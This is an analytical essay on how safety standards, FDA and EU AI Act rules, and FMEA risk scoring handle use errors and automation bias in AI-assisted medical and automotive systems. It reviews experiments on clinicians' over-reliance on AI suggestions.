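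ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers both wrong outputs and reasonably foreseeable misuse by drivers. It addresses hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's specification or performance is inadequate, such as a camera failing to recognise faded lane markings. Misuse can cause a hazard directly, as when a driver switches on a motorway system in a town. It can also make a hazard harder to control, as when a driver stops watching the road and can't take over in time. The standard excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use.

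When a lane-keeping system stops steering at roadworks, an analyst using ISO 21448 would consider the missing lane markings and the driver's inattention as parts of one scenario, without first having to decide whether the car or the driver failed. The medical standards allow a similar analysis, since ISO 14971 covers the whole device, but listing use errors in a separate table makes it easier to overlook such combinations.

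### Rules written for AI

Regulators have started to address misplaced reliance directly. The FDA's draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), asks manufacturers to consider the risks that arise when users misunderstand, misuse or lack information. Users may not know, for example, that a model performs worse on one subtype of a disease. The risk assessment should cover tasks from installing the device to interpreting its results, including maintaining the model's performance over time.

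The draft also acknowledges that users may accept a wrong output in good faith. They may be unable to check a recommendation independently, even with full information about the model. The FDA expects checking to be harder for users with little relevant training, in urgent situations, when no biological mechanism explains the output, and when the manufacturer keeps updating the model. It suggests evaluating whether people can find, understand and apply the information they need in real clinical decisions.

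Manufacturers could do much of this by adding rows to the existing table for interpretation tasks, knowledge tasks, and the person who installs the software or sets its operating point. The mammography table in the previous section already has one such row, for a misread confidence score. The FDA suggests starting with its ordinary method of task analysis, but adds that manufacturers may have to address any risk from misinterpretation, not only the risk of serious harm that makes a task critical. Reliance that builds up over months is harder to add to the table, because the user doesn't do anything differently on the day of the accident.

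The draft refers manufacturers to AAMI CR34971, which explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. ISO's own document on that subject is ISO/TS 24971-2.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the 2024 AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard it and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

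Under the EU AI Act, a hospital that uses a high-risk AI tool also has a duty to assign oversight of the tool to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect most clinical AI tools to count as high-risk. Only 26% of the hospital representatives in an EU study felt ready for the Act's obligations.

Dennstädt and colleagues write that the high-risk duties become enforceable in August 2026. The Act as adopted set August 2027 for AI in products, such as some medical devices, that need outside approval under other EU laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates.

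Article 14 of the EU AI Act is broader than a list of use errors because it covers a tendency, over-reliance on a system's output, rather than a particular act. But it addresses that tendency through the user's awareness, which is a weak control. A provider could try to meet this part of the article with a paragraph in the manual and a training course, which rank last among the controls in ISO 14971.

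### A new algorithm behind the same screen

The FDA's final guidance of May 2026 on human-factors information deals with what manufacturers send to the agency. It is not binding, but it indicates what reviewers expect. Fiala and Maiorana explain it as a series of four decision points:

- **A:** Is this a change to an existing device? If not, go to C.
- **B:** Does the change affect the user interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling? If not, submit only a conclusion and a short summary (Category 1).
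- **C:** Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a change add or affect any? If not, explain why there are no new user-test data (Category 2).
- **D:** Considering the interface's history and complexity and the existing risk controls, should the manufacturer submit user-test data? If so, submit a full report with the table of use errors and the test results (Category 3). If not, explain why (Category 2).

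Point D is new. Under the 2022 draft, a manufacturer that answered "yes" at Point C had to submit a full report, as Lenz (2026) notes in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*. Now the maker of a simple blood lancet can explain that similar products have been on sale for years, even though using the lancet involves critical tasks. But a manufacturer that replaces an infusion pump's monochrome display with a touch screen still has to submit new test data.

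In the guidance's example A.1, the manufacturer of the lesion-detection software from the first section changes the algorithm but nothing on the list at B. It therefore answers "no" at B and never reaches C, where it would have to consider whether the change affects a critical task. Yet the change is meant to alter which lesions the software marks, and so what the doctor sees.

Maiorana called the change an "algorithm improvement", and most such changes probably help. But the result also depends on how the doctor responds. Suppose the old software marks 80 of 100 lesions, and the doctor, who knows it misses some, finds 16 of the other 20. Together they find 96. The new software marks 90. If the doctor is as careful as before, she finds 8 of the other 10, for a total of 98. If she has come to trust the software and finds only 3, the total falls to 93. She has to find at least 6 of the 10 to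 match the old result.

These figures are invented, and such a large drop in attention may be rare. The kinds of lesions the software misses could also change. A doctor may have learned to look carefully for flat lesions because the old version often missed them. Suppose the new version finds flat lesions but misses more small ones, and the screen doesn't show this change. Her habit then no longer protects the patient.

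There is still a good case for the rule, because the category determines only what the manufacturer submits. Fiala and Maiorana stress that the same standard of human-factors work applies in all three categories. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers keep their human-factors records whether or not they submit them. Lenz expects that inspectors may examine these records more closely and reviewers may still ask for test results.

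A conventional user test might not detect the problem anyway, for the reasons Strigini and Gadala give. A study comparing doctors' accuracy with and without the software is better suited to detecting it, and the FDA's 2025 draft treats such a study as evidence of performance, not human factors. Requiring a new user test for every update could also delay improvements that would help patients.

The labelling may close part of the gap. In its 2025 draft, the FDA suggests that manufacturers summarise a model's accuracy and known weaknesses on a "model card", which can be part of the labelling. If the manufacturer has published such figures, a better algorithm will normally require new ones. The answer at B then becomes "yes", and the manufacturer has to consider critical tasks. A manufacturer that told its users less about accuracy could therefore have less to submit, which would be strange.

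The rule is easier to defend as a limit on paperwork than as a judgement about risk. In the FDA's sample wording for example A.1, the manufacturer says that the interface, labelling, training, users and uses are unchanged, and that "no additional risk-control measures are necessary". A manufacturer could write that with some confidence after watching doctors work with both versions for a few months. If it had only compared the two screens, it would have little evidence about whether doctors still look for the lesions the software misses.

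## How use errors are scored, in theory and in published tables

A use-related FMEA of even a moderately complex device can list hundreds of use errors, so the team needs a way to decide which to deal with first. The traditional way is to give each row three scores, usually from 1 to 10:

- **Severity:** how bad the harm would be if the failure happened and nobody corrected it.
- **Occurrence:** how often the failure, or a particular cause of it, happens.
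- **Detection:** how likely the failure is to go unnoticed until it is too late. A high score means that it is hard to notice.

The team multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number (RPN), which lies between 1 and 1,000, and starts with the highest.

### The arithmetic of the RPN

Many radiotherapy departments take their scores from a scale that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) developed. These are some of its levels:

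| Score | Occurrence | Severity | Failures that go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | No effect | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.02% | Inconvenience | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.1% | Minor error in the dose | 1% |
| 6 | Under 0.5% | Limited side effects, or too little radiation to the tumour | 5% |
| 8 | Under 2% | Potentially serious side effects or underdose | 15% |
| 10 | Over 5% | Catastrophic | Over 20% |

The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without fixing the distances between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the problems that arise when teams multiply such scores, drawing on an earlier critique by Bowles.

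Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can be the product of three scores. Multiples of 11 are impossible, for example, and the five highest possible values are 1,000, 900, 810, 800 and 729. Many different risks therefore share an RPN. For example, 24 combinations of scores give 72. The two rows below also have the same RPN, although the first could be a frequent inconvenience and the second a rarer error that seriously injures someone.

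| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | RPN if severity rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 256 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 216 |

If the team raises the severity score by one point, the RPN rises by 64 in the first row and by only 24 in the second.

Perreault and colleagues treat the RPN as a way to sort rows rather than as a measurement, but it can also sort them wrongly. Suppose two errors both have a severity of 10. The first happens in 1 of every 10,000 treatments (occurrence 1), and staff miss it a quarter of the time (detection 10), so its RPN is 100. The second happens in 1 of every 1,000 treatments (occurrence 4), and staff miss it 1% of the time (detection 4), so its RPN is 160. The second error ranks higher, yet it harms 10 patients in a million, compared with 25 for the first. The AAPM's scores rise by one when the real frequency doubles or more, so multiplying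 them tends to understate the risk of errors that are rare but hard to detect, as a model's wrong answers can easily be.

Teams can partly protect themselves by sorting the table twice, once by RPN and once by severity. AAPM's *TG100 Implementation Guide* describes this practice as common. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, tried another solution at a British cancer centre that treats lung tumours with radiation. They subtracted 1 from each score and wrote the resulting digits in the order severity, occurrence, detection, so a failure with scores of 9, 4 and 10 became 839.

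The two methods ranked the failures very differently. By RPN, the highest-ranked failure was coaching patients to control their breathing when they didn't need it (5 × 8 × 10 = 400). Treating the wrong patient had an RPN of only 40 and missed the top ten, but its code of 911 put it near the top of the other list. Only four failures were in both top tens, including a staff member overriding a failed automatic dose check, which no later step would detect. The code also has a weakness, because a fatal error that almost never happens will always outrank a frequent one that causes serious injury.

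### Rating severity alone

Usability specialists have largely stopped using the RPN for use errors. Strochlic and Wiklund, in *Medical Device Use Error*, call it outdated and recommend using only the severity of the harm to decide which errors need a control.

Like the FDA, Strochlic and Wiklund argue that nobody can estimate the likelihood of a use error well. An engineer can operate a switch a million times to find its failure rate, but no company can ask 10,000 nurses to program an infusion pump and count the few who make a rare mistake. Analysts' guesses could differ by several orders of magnitude, and one low guess could lead a team to dismiss a deadly error. They would use likelihood only as extra information at the end, when the team judges the risk that remains after adding controls.

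They concede that severity without likelihood is not, strictly speaking, risk. They also admit that severity can be hard to rate, because a needlestick may cause a moment's pain or may transmit HIV.

This seems a worthwhile tradeoff for a pump, because the rule is simple and stops a team from arguing away a serious hazard. But it has at least three drawbacks, all of which matter more for machine-learning products.

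First, the table can't show that a control works. Perreault and colleagues note that design changes rarely lower the severity score, because the team rates severity on the assumption that the failure has happened. If the designers of the mammography aid hid its suggested category until the radiologist had entered her own, and she then accepted a wrong "benign" 10% of the time instead of 30%, the error would still be rated "serious".

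Second, frequent harms of moderate severity get little attention. A misread confidence score that leads to an unnecessary biopsy is a moderate harm whether it happens to five women a year or 5,000.

Third, the team loses the detection score along with the occurrence score. The FDA's table has no column for whether anyone would notice the error before it harmed the patient, which is often the main uncertainty when an output is wrong.

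The case for ignoring likelihood is also weaker here, because the manufacturer already knows roughly how often the output is wrong. The imaginary aid from the first section left 1 tumour in 10 unmarked. If 100,000 women have a scan and 1,000 of them have a tumour, radiologists will see about 100 tumours without a mark. Whether they miss 20 or 60 of these is unknown, but a researcher can find out by showing radiologists such images. A nurse's rare slip is harder to study this way because researchers can't produce it on demand. Human reliability analysis, which estimates the probability of an error from the task and its conditions, is another possible source of numbers.

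### Two hospital teams and their incidents

Even a perfect scoring method is of little use if the team leaves out important failures or can't agree on the scores. Shebl and colleagues tested for both problems in 2009 at two English teaching hospitals in the same National Health Service trust. A team from several professions at each hospital analysed how the hospital prescribed, gave and monitored vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can be toxic if the dose is too high.

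The researchers then searched the trust's incident reports for the previous three years and found 22 relevant incidents. Thirteen were of types that the teams had foreseen. Of the other nine, two involved prescribing the wrong route for the drug and seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. This gap is surprising because forgetting to do something is perhaps the most obvious kind of use error, and an analyst using SHERPA's guidewords would have considered omission at every action.

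The teams' scores didn't match the reports either. Staff who reported incidents rated them all as causing minor harm or none, while the teams gave most of the same failures a severity of 5 to 7. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, but the reporters expected about one a year.

Pessimism alone may not explain why the teams' scores differed from the hospital reports. The reporters knew how each case had ended, whereas the teams had to imagine how it might end. Hospital reports also miss most of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a reporting system picked up about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found in patients' records. At that rate, a failure that happened every month would appear in the database less than once a year, so the two estimates could both be right.

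The same researchers also compared the two teams' tables with each other. The teams had described the work in much the same five steps, and each had listed 50 failures, but only 17 failures were on both lists. Their scores differed so much that the teams would have set different priorities.

Gilmore and Rowbottom found similar disagreement within one team. Its members separately scored 34 failures, and for 17 of them at least one score varied by more than 5 points on the 10-point scale. The team settled these differences in a two-hour meeting. Gilmore and Rowbottom checked the final list against 38 incidents from two years and found that 13 were missing from it. Nine of the 13 were delays or appointment problems, which suggests that the team had thought mainly about errors in the treatment itself.

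Ashley and Armitage (2010) showed in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* that a team can rank the same failures differently depending on whether it averages its members' scores or agrees on scores through discussion. They preferred agreement because people then have to explain their reasons. Scores are even harder to compare between hospitals. The *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* compiles scores for hundreds of high-risk failures, with a warning not to use them for any analysis, partly because the scales varied from study to study.

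The AAPM's guide says it is fine for two groups to produce different FMEAs, since every department works differently. That is reasonable for two departments with different equipment, but less convincing for two teams in one trust that gave the same drugs in the same five steps.

A department can replace some of the guesswork with its own records if two people perform the same check one after the other. Suppose the first checker catches 40 wrong entries in a year and the second catches 8 that the first missed. If the two are equally good, each catches 80% of the errors that reach them, so there were about 50 errors and both checkers missed 2. This calculation assumes the checkers work independently. If both look at the same software's suggestion and tend to believe it, they will miss the same errors, and the department will think it has caught nearly everything.

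### Over-reliance in published tables

Four published analyses of AI-assisted work differ in where they place over-reliance in the table. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) scores a simplified hospital workflow in which software might mark possible tumours on a scan and physicians then decide on treatment.

Two more analyses concern the Radiation Planning Assistant, a program from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston that outlines tumours and organs on a CT scan and plans the radiation beams. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) tested whether staff would catch seven failures from an earlier FMEA of the program. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026)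 looked for failures that earlier teams had missed.

The fourth, in Yang and Ha's *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* (2026), covers software that summarises counselling sessions and predicts the risk of depression, anxiety or addiction.

| Analysis | Failure | Where over-reliance appears | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
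| Mercolli and colleagues | Physician misinterprets the data | Not named; the cause is "faulty AI output" | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 |
| Nealon and colleagues | Program outlines the target wrongly | Category, alongside software error | 5 | 9 | 6 | 270 |
| Nair and colleagues | User skips a quality check | Not named; the cause is "operator error" | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
| Yang and Ha | Automation bias | The failure itself | None | None | None | None |

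#### A detection score of 2

Mercolli and colleagues' row has a detection score of 2, which on the AAPM's scale means that only 0.2% of such errors go unnoticed. Someone, presumably the physician or a colleague, would have to catch 499 of every 500 misinterpretations that the software causes. The same table has a separate row for the software's own wrong predictions, with a detection score of 10, meaning that more than 20% go unnoticed. Mercolli and colleagues justify the 10 by saying that a wrong output might lead to wrong treatment without anyone detecting it, but they don't explain the 2. Replacing it with 10 would raise the RPN from 120 to 600, by far the highest in the table.

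The occurrence scores are also inconsistent, because they imply that faulty AI output misleads physicians more often than the AI is wrong. The three listed causes of a wrong prediction have scores of 1, 2 and 3, which correspond to rates that total about 0.08% of cases. Faulty AI output as a cause of misinterpretation has a score of 6, or between 0.2% and 0.5%.

Mercolli and colleagues offer the table as a simple illustration and acknowledge that such scores are subjective, so these details shouldn't count too heavily against them. But the same assumption about the physician also supports their main conclusion. They argue that a clinic can safely use even an unreliable model if the clinic strengthens the human check, because a wrong prescription requires both a wrong output and a physician who fails to recognise it.

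The protection this gives depends on whether the two failures are independent. Suppose the software misses 10% of tumours and a physician working alone would also miss 10%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same 1% of tumours. If the physician looks less carefully where the software has marked nothing, and so misses half of the tumours the software missed, both miss the same 5%. Scoring each failure separately in its own row leaves out this dependence.

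#### Skipped checks and silent assumptions

The Radiation Planning Assistant has probably had more published FMEAs than most AI products. The first, *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, listed 68 failures for one type of treatment plan. A second, in 2022, listed 290 for the whole workflow, 126 of which could happen only because of the automation. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* points out that the largest group involved people editing, reviewing and uploading the outlines. One failure in the 2022 table was that staff would not carry out the necessary physics checks, which the team attributed to automation bias.

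For the 2026 study, Nair and colleagues asked four language models, all now well behind the leading ones, to suggest further failures. The models produced 190. The team removed 67 duplicates and 44 that were vague, implausible or irrelevant, which left 79 that the earlier analyses had not listed. The team attributed 40 of these to software errors and 19 to operator errors.

The experts then scored the 79 without looking at the models' scores. Only three had an RPN above 125, the threshold for high risk in the 2022 study, and all three concerned responsibility. In these, users skip a quality check, leave the responsibility to others without saying so, or work in a clinic where nobody has the job of checking the outlines.

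In the row for the skipped check, the user assumes that the program has already done all the checking. Nair and colleagues distinguish this from the automation bias in the 2022 table, where users trusted the plan too much to review it. In this row, users are mistaken about whose job the review is. The distinction is useful for choosing a remedy, since a clinic can correct that mistake by assigning the review to a particular person. The difference is slight, however, because a physicist who skips the check because "the program has already checked everything" is relying on automation by most definitions, and an observer would see the same omission in both cases. Two clinics that used the program in South Africa told the researchers that this belief could make staff complacent, although both already assigned the checks to particular people.

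The language models scored the failures much more harshly than the experts did:

| Average over 79 failures | Language models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

Nair and colleagues conclude from the gap that experts should review the models' scores carefully. That is sensible, and part of the gap is an artefact, because the team kept the version with the higher RPN when two suggestions overlapped. But the experts had all worked with the program for at least three years, and several had helped to develop such software. They may have been right that colleagues would notice most errors, or they may have been too confident in a process they knew well. The study had no measured detection rates to show which was true.

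#### Scores against tests

Nealon and colleagues measured some detection rates by planting errors in the program's inputs and asking staff to review those inputs, without telling them there were errors to find. The groups were tiny, so the results are only a rough guide.

One planted error, a wrong choice of lymph nodes for treatment, had a detection score of 2, but two of the first four trainee doctors missed it. After the designers rearranged the form, five new trainees all caught it. Another planted error, an outline with several slices missing, had a detection score of 5. On the AAPM's scale, that would mean that 2% of such errors go unnoticed, but every physicist missed it in the final round. Several explained that reviewing outlines wasn't their job. The test had revealed this confusion about responsibility three years before it appeared in the language models' output.

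Nealon and colleagues barely tested the error they linked to automation bias, a wrongly outlined target. They removed it from the set after the first physicist's session because physicists said they would leave that check to the physician. Two of the seven RPNs in the published table also don't equal the product of their scores: 6 × 4 × 5 is given as 150 instead of 120, and 4 × 3 × 5 as 120 instead of 60.

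A later test of the same program showed a different weakness in the detection score. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), five physicists reviewed 20 automatically generated plans for prostate cancer. Some plans had the wrong dose, and others had the wrong margin, the band of extra tissue around the target that allows for movement and other uncertainties. The physicists caught about 80% of the wrong doses and raised no false alarms about the dose.

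For the margins, two of the physicists missed every error. The other three caught every error but accepted only 13%, 31% and 63% of the correct margins. By the usual definition, these three had perfect detection, because the detection score does not include false alarms. In a real clinic, colleagues would probably soon stop listening to someone who objected to most correct plans.

The AAPM's scale also gives a detection score of 10 to every failure that people miss more than 20% of the time. A redesign that cut the share of missed errors from 80% to 25% would therefore leave the score unchanged. A team that wanted to score detection using measured rates of over-reliance would need a scale with separate scores for miss rates above 20%.

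#### Automation bias as a row of its own

Of the four, Yang and Ha address automation bias most directly. They list it as a failure and describe the harm as clinicians possibly trusting fluent text too much. Their control is to display each summary as a draft that a clinician must actively confirm, edit or reject. They took this failure from the general literature on clinical AI and didn't observe it in their own material, and they gave no scores.

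Naming the tendency makes it hard to overlook, but an analyst would still have to ask what a clinician might accept, such as a summary that leaves out a mention of suicide. Requiring a click is also a weaker control than it appears, because a tired counsellor could confirm a draft without reading it.

Automatic warnings may not help much either. Yang and Ha used a set of rules to check 139 generated summaries for problems such as missing sections, unsupported statements and overly medical language. The rules flagged 127 summaries (91%). Yang and Ha stress that a flag is a prompt for review, not a confirmed error, but clinicians will learn little from flags if nearly every draft has one.

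### Controllability in cars

The car safety standard ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), has a counterpart to the detection score called controllability, which is whether the driver or other people nearby could avoid the harm. The standard covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics or software malfunction. For each hazardous event, analysts rate controllability, the severity of the harm, and exposure, which is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.

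| Rating | Meaning | Share of people who could avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% |

Analysts look up the combination of these ratings in a table rather than multiplying them. The table gives a safety level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous engineering, or no level for the mildest combinations. Suppose a malfunction makes a lane-keeping system stop steering on a motorway, and the analysts give it the highest ratings for severity and exposure. The steering function then needs level D if the event is rated C3, level C if it is rated C2 and level B if it is rated C1. A more optimistic rating of the driver's ability to control the event therefore reduces the manufacturer's work, just as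 a low detection score lowers a row's priority in an FMEA.

Controllability is broader than detection because it also covers whether a person can fix the problem after noticing it. A driver who sees the car drifting needs enough time and skill to correct it. Controllability also suits control actions such as steering better than detection does, because the driver can't review and reject them before they take effect.

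Manufacturers justify the rating by expert judgement and, where they can, by tests with ordinary drivers. ISO 26262 accepts a test in which 20 out of 20 drivers keep control as suitable evidence for C2. From that result, the manufacturer can be 95% confident only that at least 86% of drivers would keep control. Showing 90% with the same confidence takes 29 successes without a failure, and showing the 99% needed for C1 takes 299. Few companies would run a test that large for one malfunction, so a C1 rating will usually depend mostly on expert judgement.

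The rating also assumes that the driver is fit to drive, has a licence and obeys the law. The driver at the roadworks could meet all these conditions and still believe that the car was steering itself. His case comes under ISO 21448 instead, but it raises the same question of whether he could regain control in time.

As with medical devices, a short test can't show the over-reliance that develops over months of use. Controllability describes what share of drivers can cope with an event, not how often each driver is paying enough attention to do so.

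## Automation bias

Detection scores and controllability ratings both depend on an estimate of how often a person will catch a machine's error. Automation bias makes that estimate unstable, because people who rely on a machine tend to check it less. The same use error, such as "accepts a wrong suggestion", can be several times more likely with one model or group of users than with another.

### Following advice and missing what has no mark

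Researchers usually call it an error of commission when a user follows an aid's wrong advice, and an error of omission when a user misses something the aid did not flag. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* uses both terms this way.

The usual explanation for automation bias is that people use the output as a shortcut. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes operators who rely on the output instead of finding and weighing evidence themselves. A fluent recommendation makes this easier because accepting it takes much less effort than coming up with an alternative. Much of the early research was on aviation. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, concluded that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have.

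An AI's output may also lead people to look less. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without an AI's prompts. Of the cancers the AI had missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. When falsely reassured by the AI, they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

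The experiment was small and contained far more AI errors than would occur in a normal clinic. Still, it illustrates why omissions are so hard to list as use errors, since the only outward sign of one may be a slightly shorter look at part of an image.

The problem may not be specific to machines. Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. A team that replaces the software's suggestion with a colleague's written opinion may therefore gain little.

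### Experiments with wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the most cited experiment in this area, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

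| Radiologists | Correct answers when the suggestion was right | Correct answers when it was wrong | Average correct out of 12 wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases with misleading suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the image was.

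These figures are easy to overinterpret. The researchers did not compare the results with reading without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The 79.7% is therefore accuracy with correct advice, which may well be higher than unaided accuracy. If an inexperienced radiologist would have got 60% right alone, the wrong advice lowered her accuracy by 40 percentage points rather than 60. Some wrong answers may also have differed from the system's suggestion, so 80% is an upper limit on how often the inexperienced group followed wrong advice. No patient's treatment depended on the answers.

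*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. They gave 44 physicians six written cases and 75 minutes to diagnose them. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

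The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with the unaltered suggestions and 73.3% with the altered set. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's suggestions were also unaltered. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group's leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. The physicians were also free to ignore ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% consulted it, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger.

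Unlike the previous two experiments, a third shows how often doctors would have made the same mistakes alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced diagnoses, but the doctors could see them in only 140. The researchers could therefore count how often a doctor reached the assistant's wrong diagnosis without having seen it.

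| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations in which the AI was wrong | 51 | 47 |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one | 29 (57%) | 19 (40%) |

The difference of about 17 percentage points could be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval ran from about −3 to +37 points. Overall, the assistant helped. After statistical adjustment, the doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. However, the comparison group had no reference materials, which probably made the assistant look more helpful. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

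The 40% figure shows that doctors and the AI often made the same mistake independently, presumably because some cases mislead both. So a matching wrong answer is not in itself evidence of automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted every answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, so its count could easily include mistakes the trainees would have made anyway.

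### Results that show little or no bias

Some studies find no automation bias, at least in some users. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI, which sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). On scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI, down from 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

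This result looks better for experts than that of the mammography experiment, possibly because a reader can examine the spot marked on an artery, whereas a suggested category is a judgement about the whole image. But with only 30 readings per group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for automation bias in working clinics. Their trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. A chatbot interviewed patients and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis, which a specialist read just before the consultation. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by specialists who had received a report from notes by specialists who had not. Tao and colleagues took this as compelling evidence that the specialists were not simply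 adopting the chatbot's conclusions.

That conclusion seems too strong. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report. The researchers planted no errors, and the chatbot's reports openly disagreed with the specialists' notes in fewer than 6% of cases. When a report is right, a specialist who copies it and one who thinks independently will write much the same note. The trial is reassuring about routine cases but provides little evidence about what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

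Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) calls users under-reliant if they fail to benefit from an AI's better performance, as when a doctor rejects a correct diagnosis. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find some aversion to algorithms, and that highly trained experts show it most. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on difficult written cases, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody tested why the physicians gained so little, but they may have rejected good advice.

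The best evidence that over-reliance need not outweigh the benefits comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which more than 100,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard two readers. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% less reading. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. Some radiologists may still have missed tumours because the AI had missed them, and the trial shows only that the gains elsewhere were at least as large.

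An FMEA that includes a row for accepting wrong advice also needs a row for rejecting correct advice, because a control that makes users more sceptical can reduce the first error and increase the second.

### The probability that both fail

The probability that a model's output is wrong and the user accepts it is:

P(model wrong and user accepts) = P(model wrong) × P(user accepts, given that the model is wrong)

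This formula is always true, but using a general rate of human error for the second term wrongly assumes that the user works independently of the model. Suppose the model is wrong 5% of the time and the team assumes that people make mistakes 20% of the time. The product is 1%. If people instead accept 80% of the wrong outputs, which was the upper limit for inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, the product is 4%.

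The table shows the result for 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. One of its rates comes from a study that *Black Box Warning* cites on automated electrocardiogram readings. In that study, clinicians accepted a quarter of the false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

| Basis for the acceptance rate | Acceptance rate | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed independent human error | 20% | 100 |
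| Electrocardiogram readings | 25% | 125 |
| Family doctors, AI's answer hidden | 40% | 202 |
| Very experienced radiologists, at most | 54.5% | 273 |
| Family doctors, AI's answer visible | 57% | 285 |
| Inexperienced radiologists, at most | 80% | 401 |

The tasks differed too much for these rates to reliably predict another product's performance. But the rates do show how much depends on the second term, and they suggest that removing automation bias would not make people's errors independent of the model's. If the consultation study is right, hiding the AI's answer would lower the rate from 57% to 40%, still twice the assumed 20%, because some cases are hard for both people and models.

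An FMEA hides this dependence if it scores the model's error and the user's failure to catch it in separate rows. For medical AI, Quality Digest recommends putting both in a single row, as the occurrence and detection scores. A model with 94% accuracy gets an occurrence score based on a failure rate of about 6%, and detection scores typically run from 6 to 10 because AI failures are often silent. These detection scores are more realistic than assuming users catch nearly every error, but nothing in the row links them to the occurrence score.

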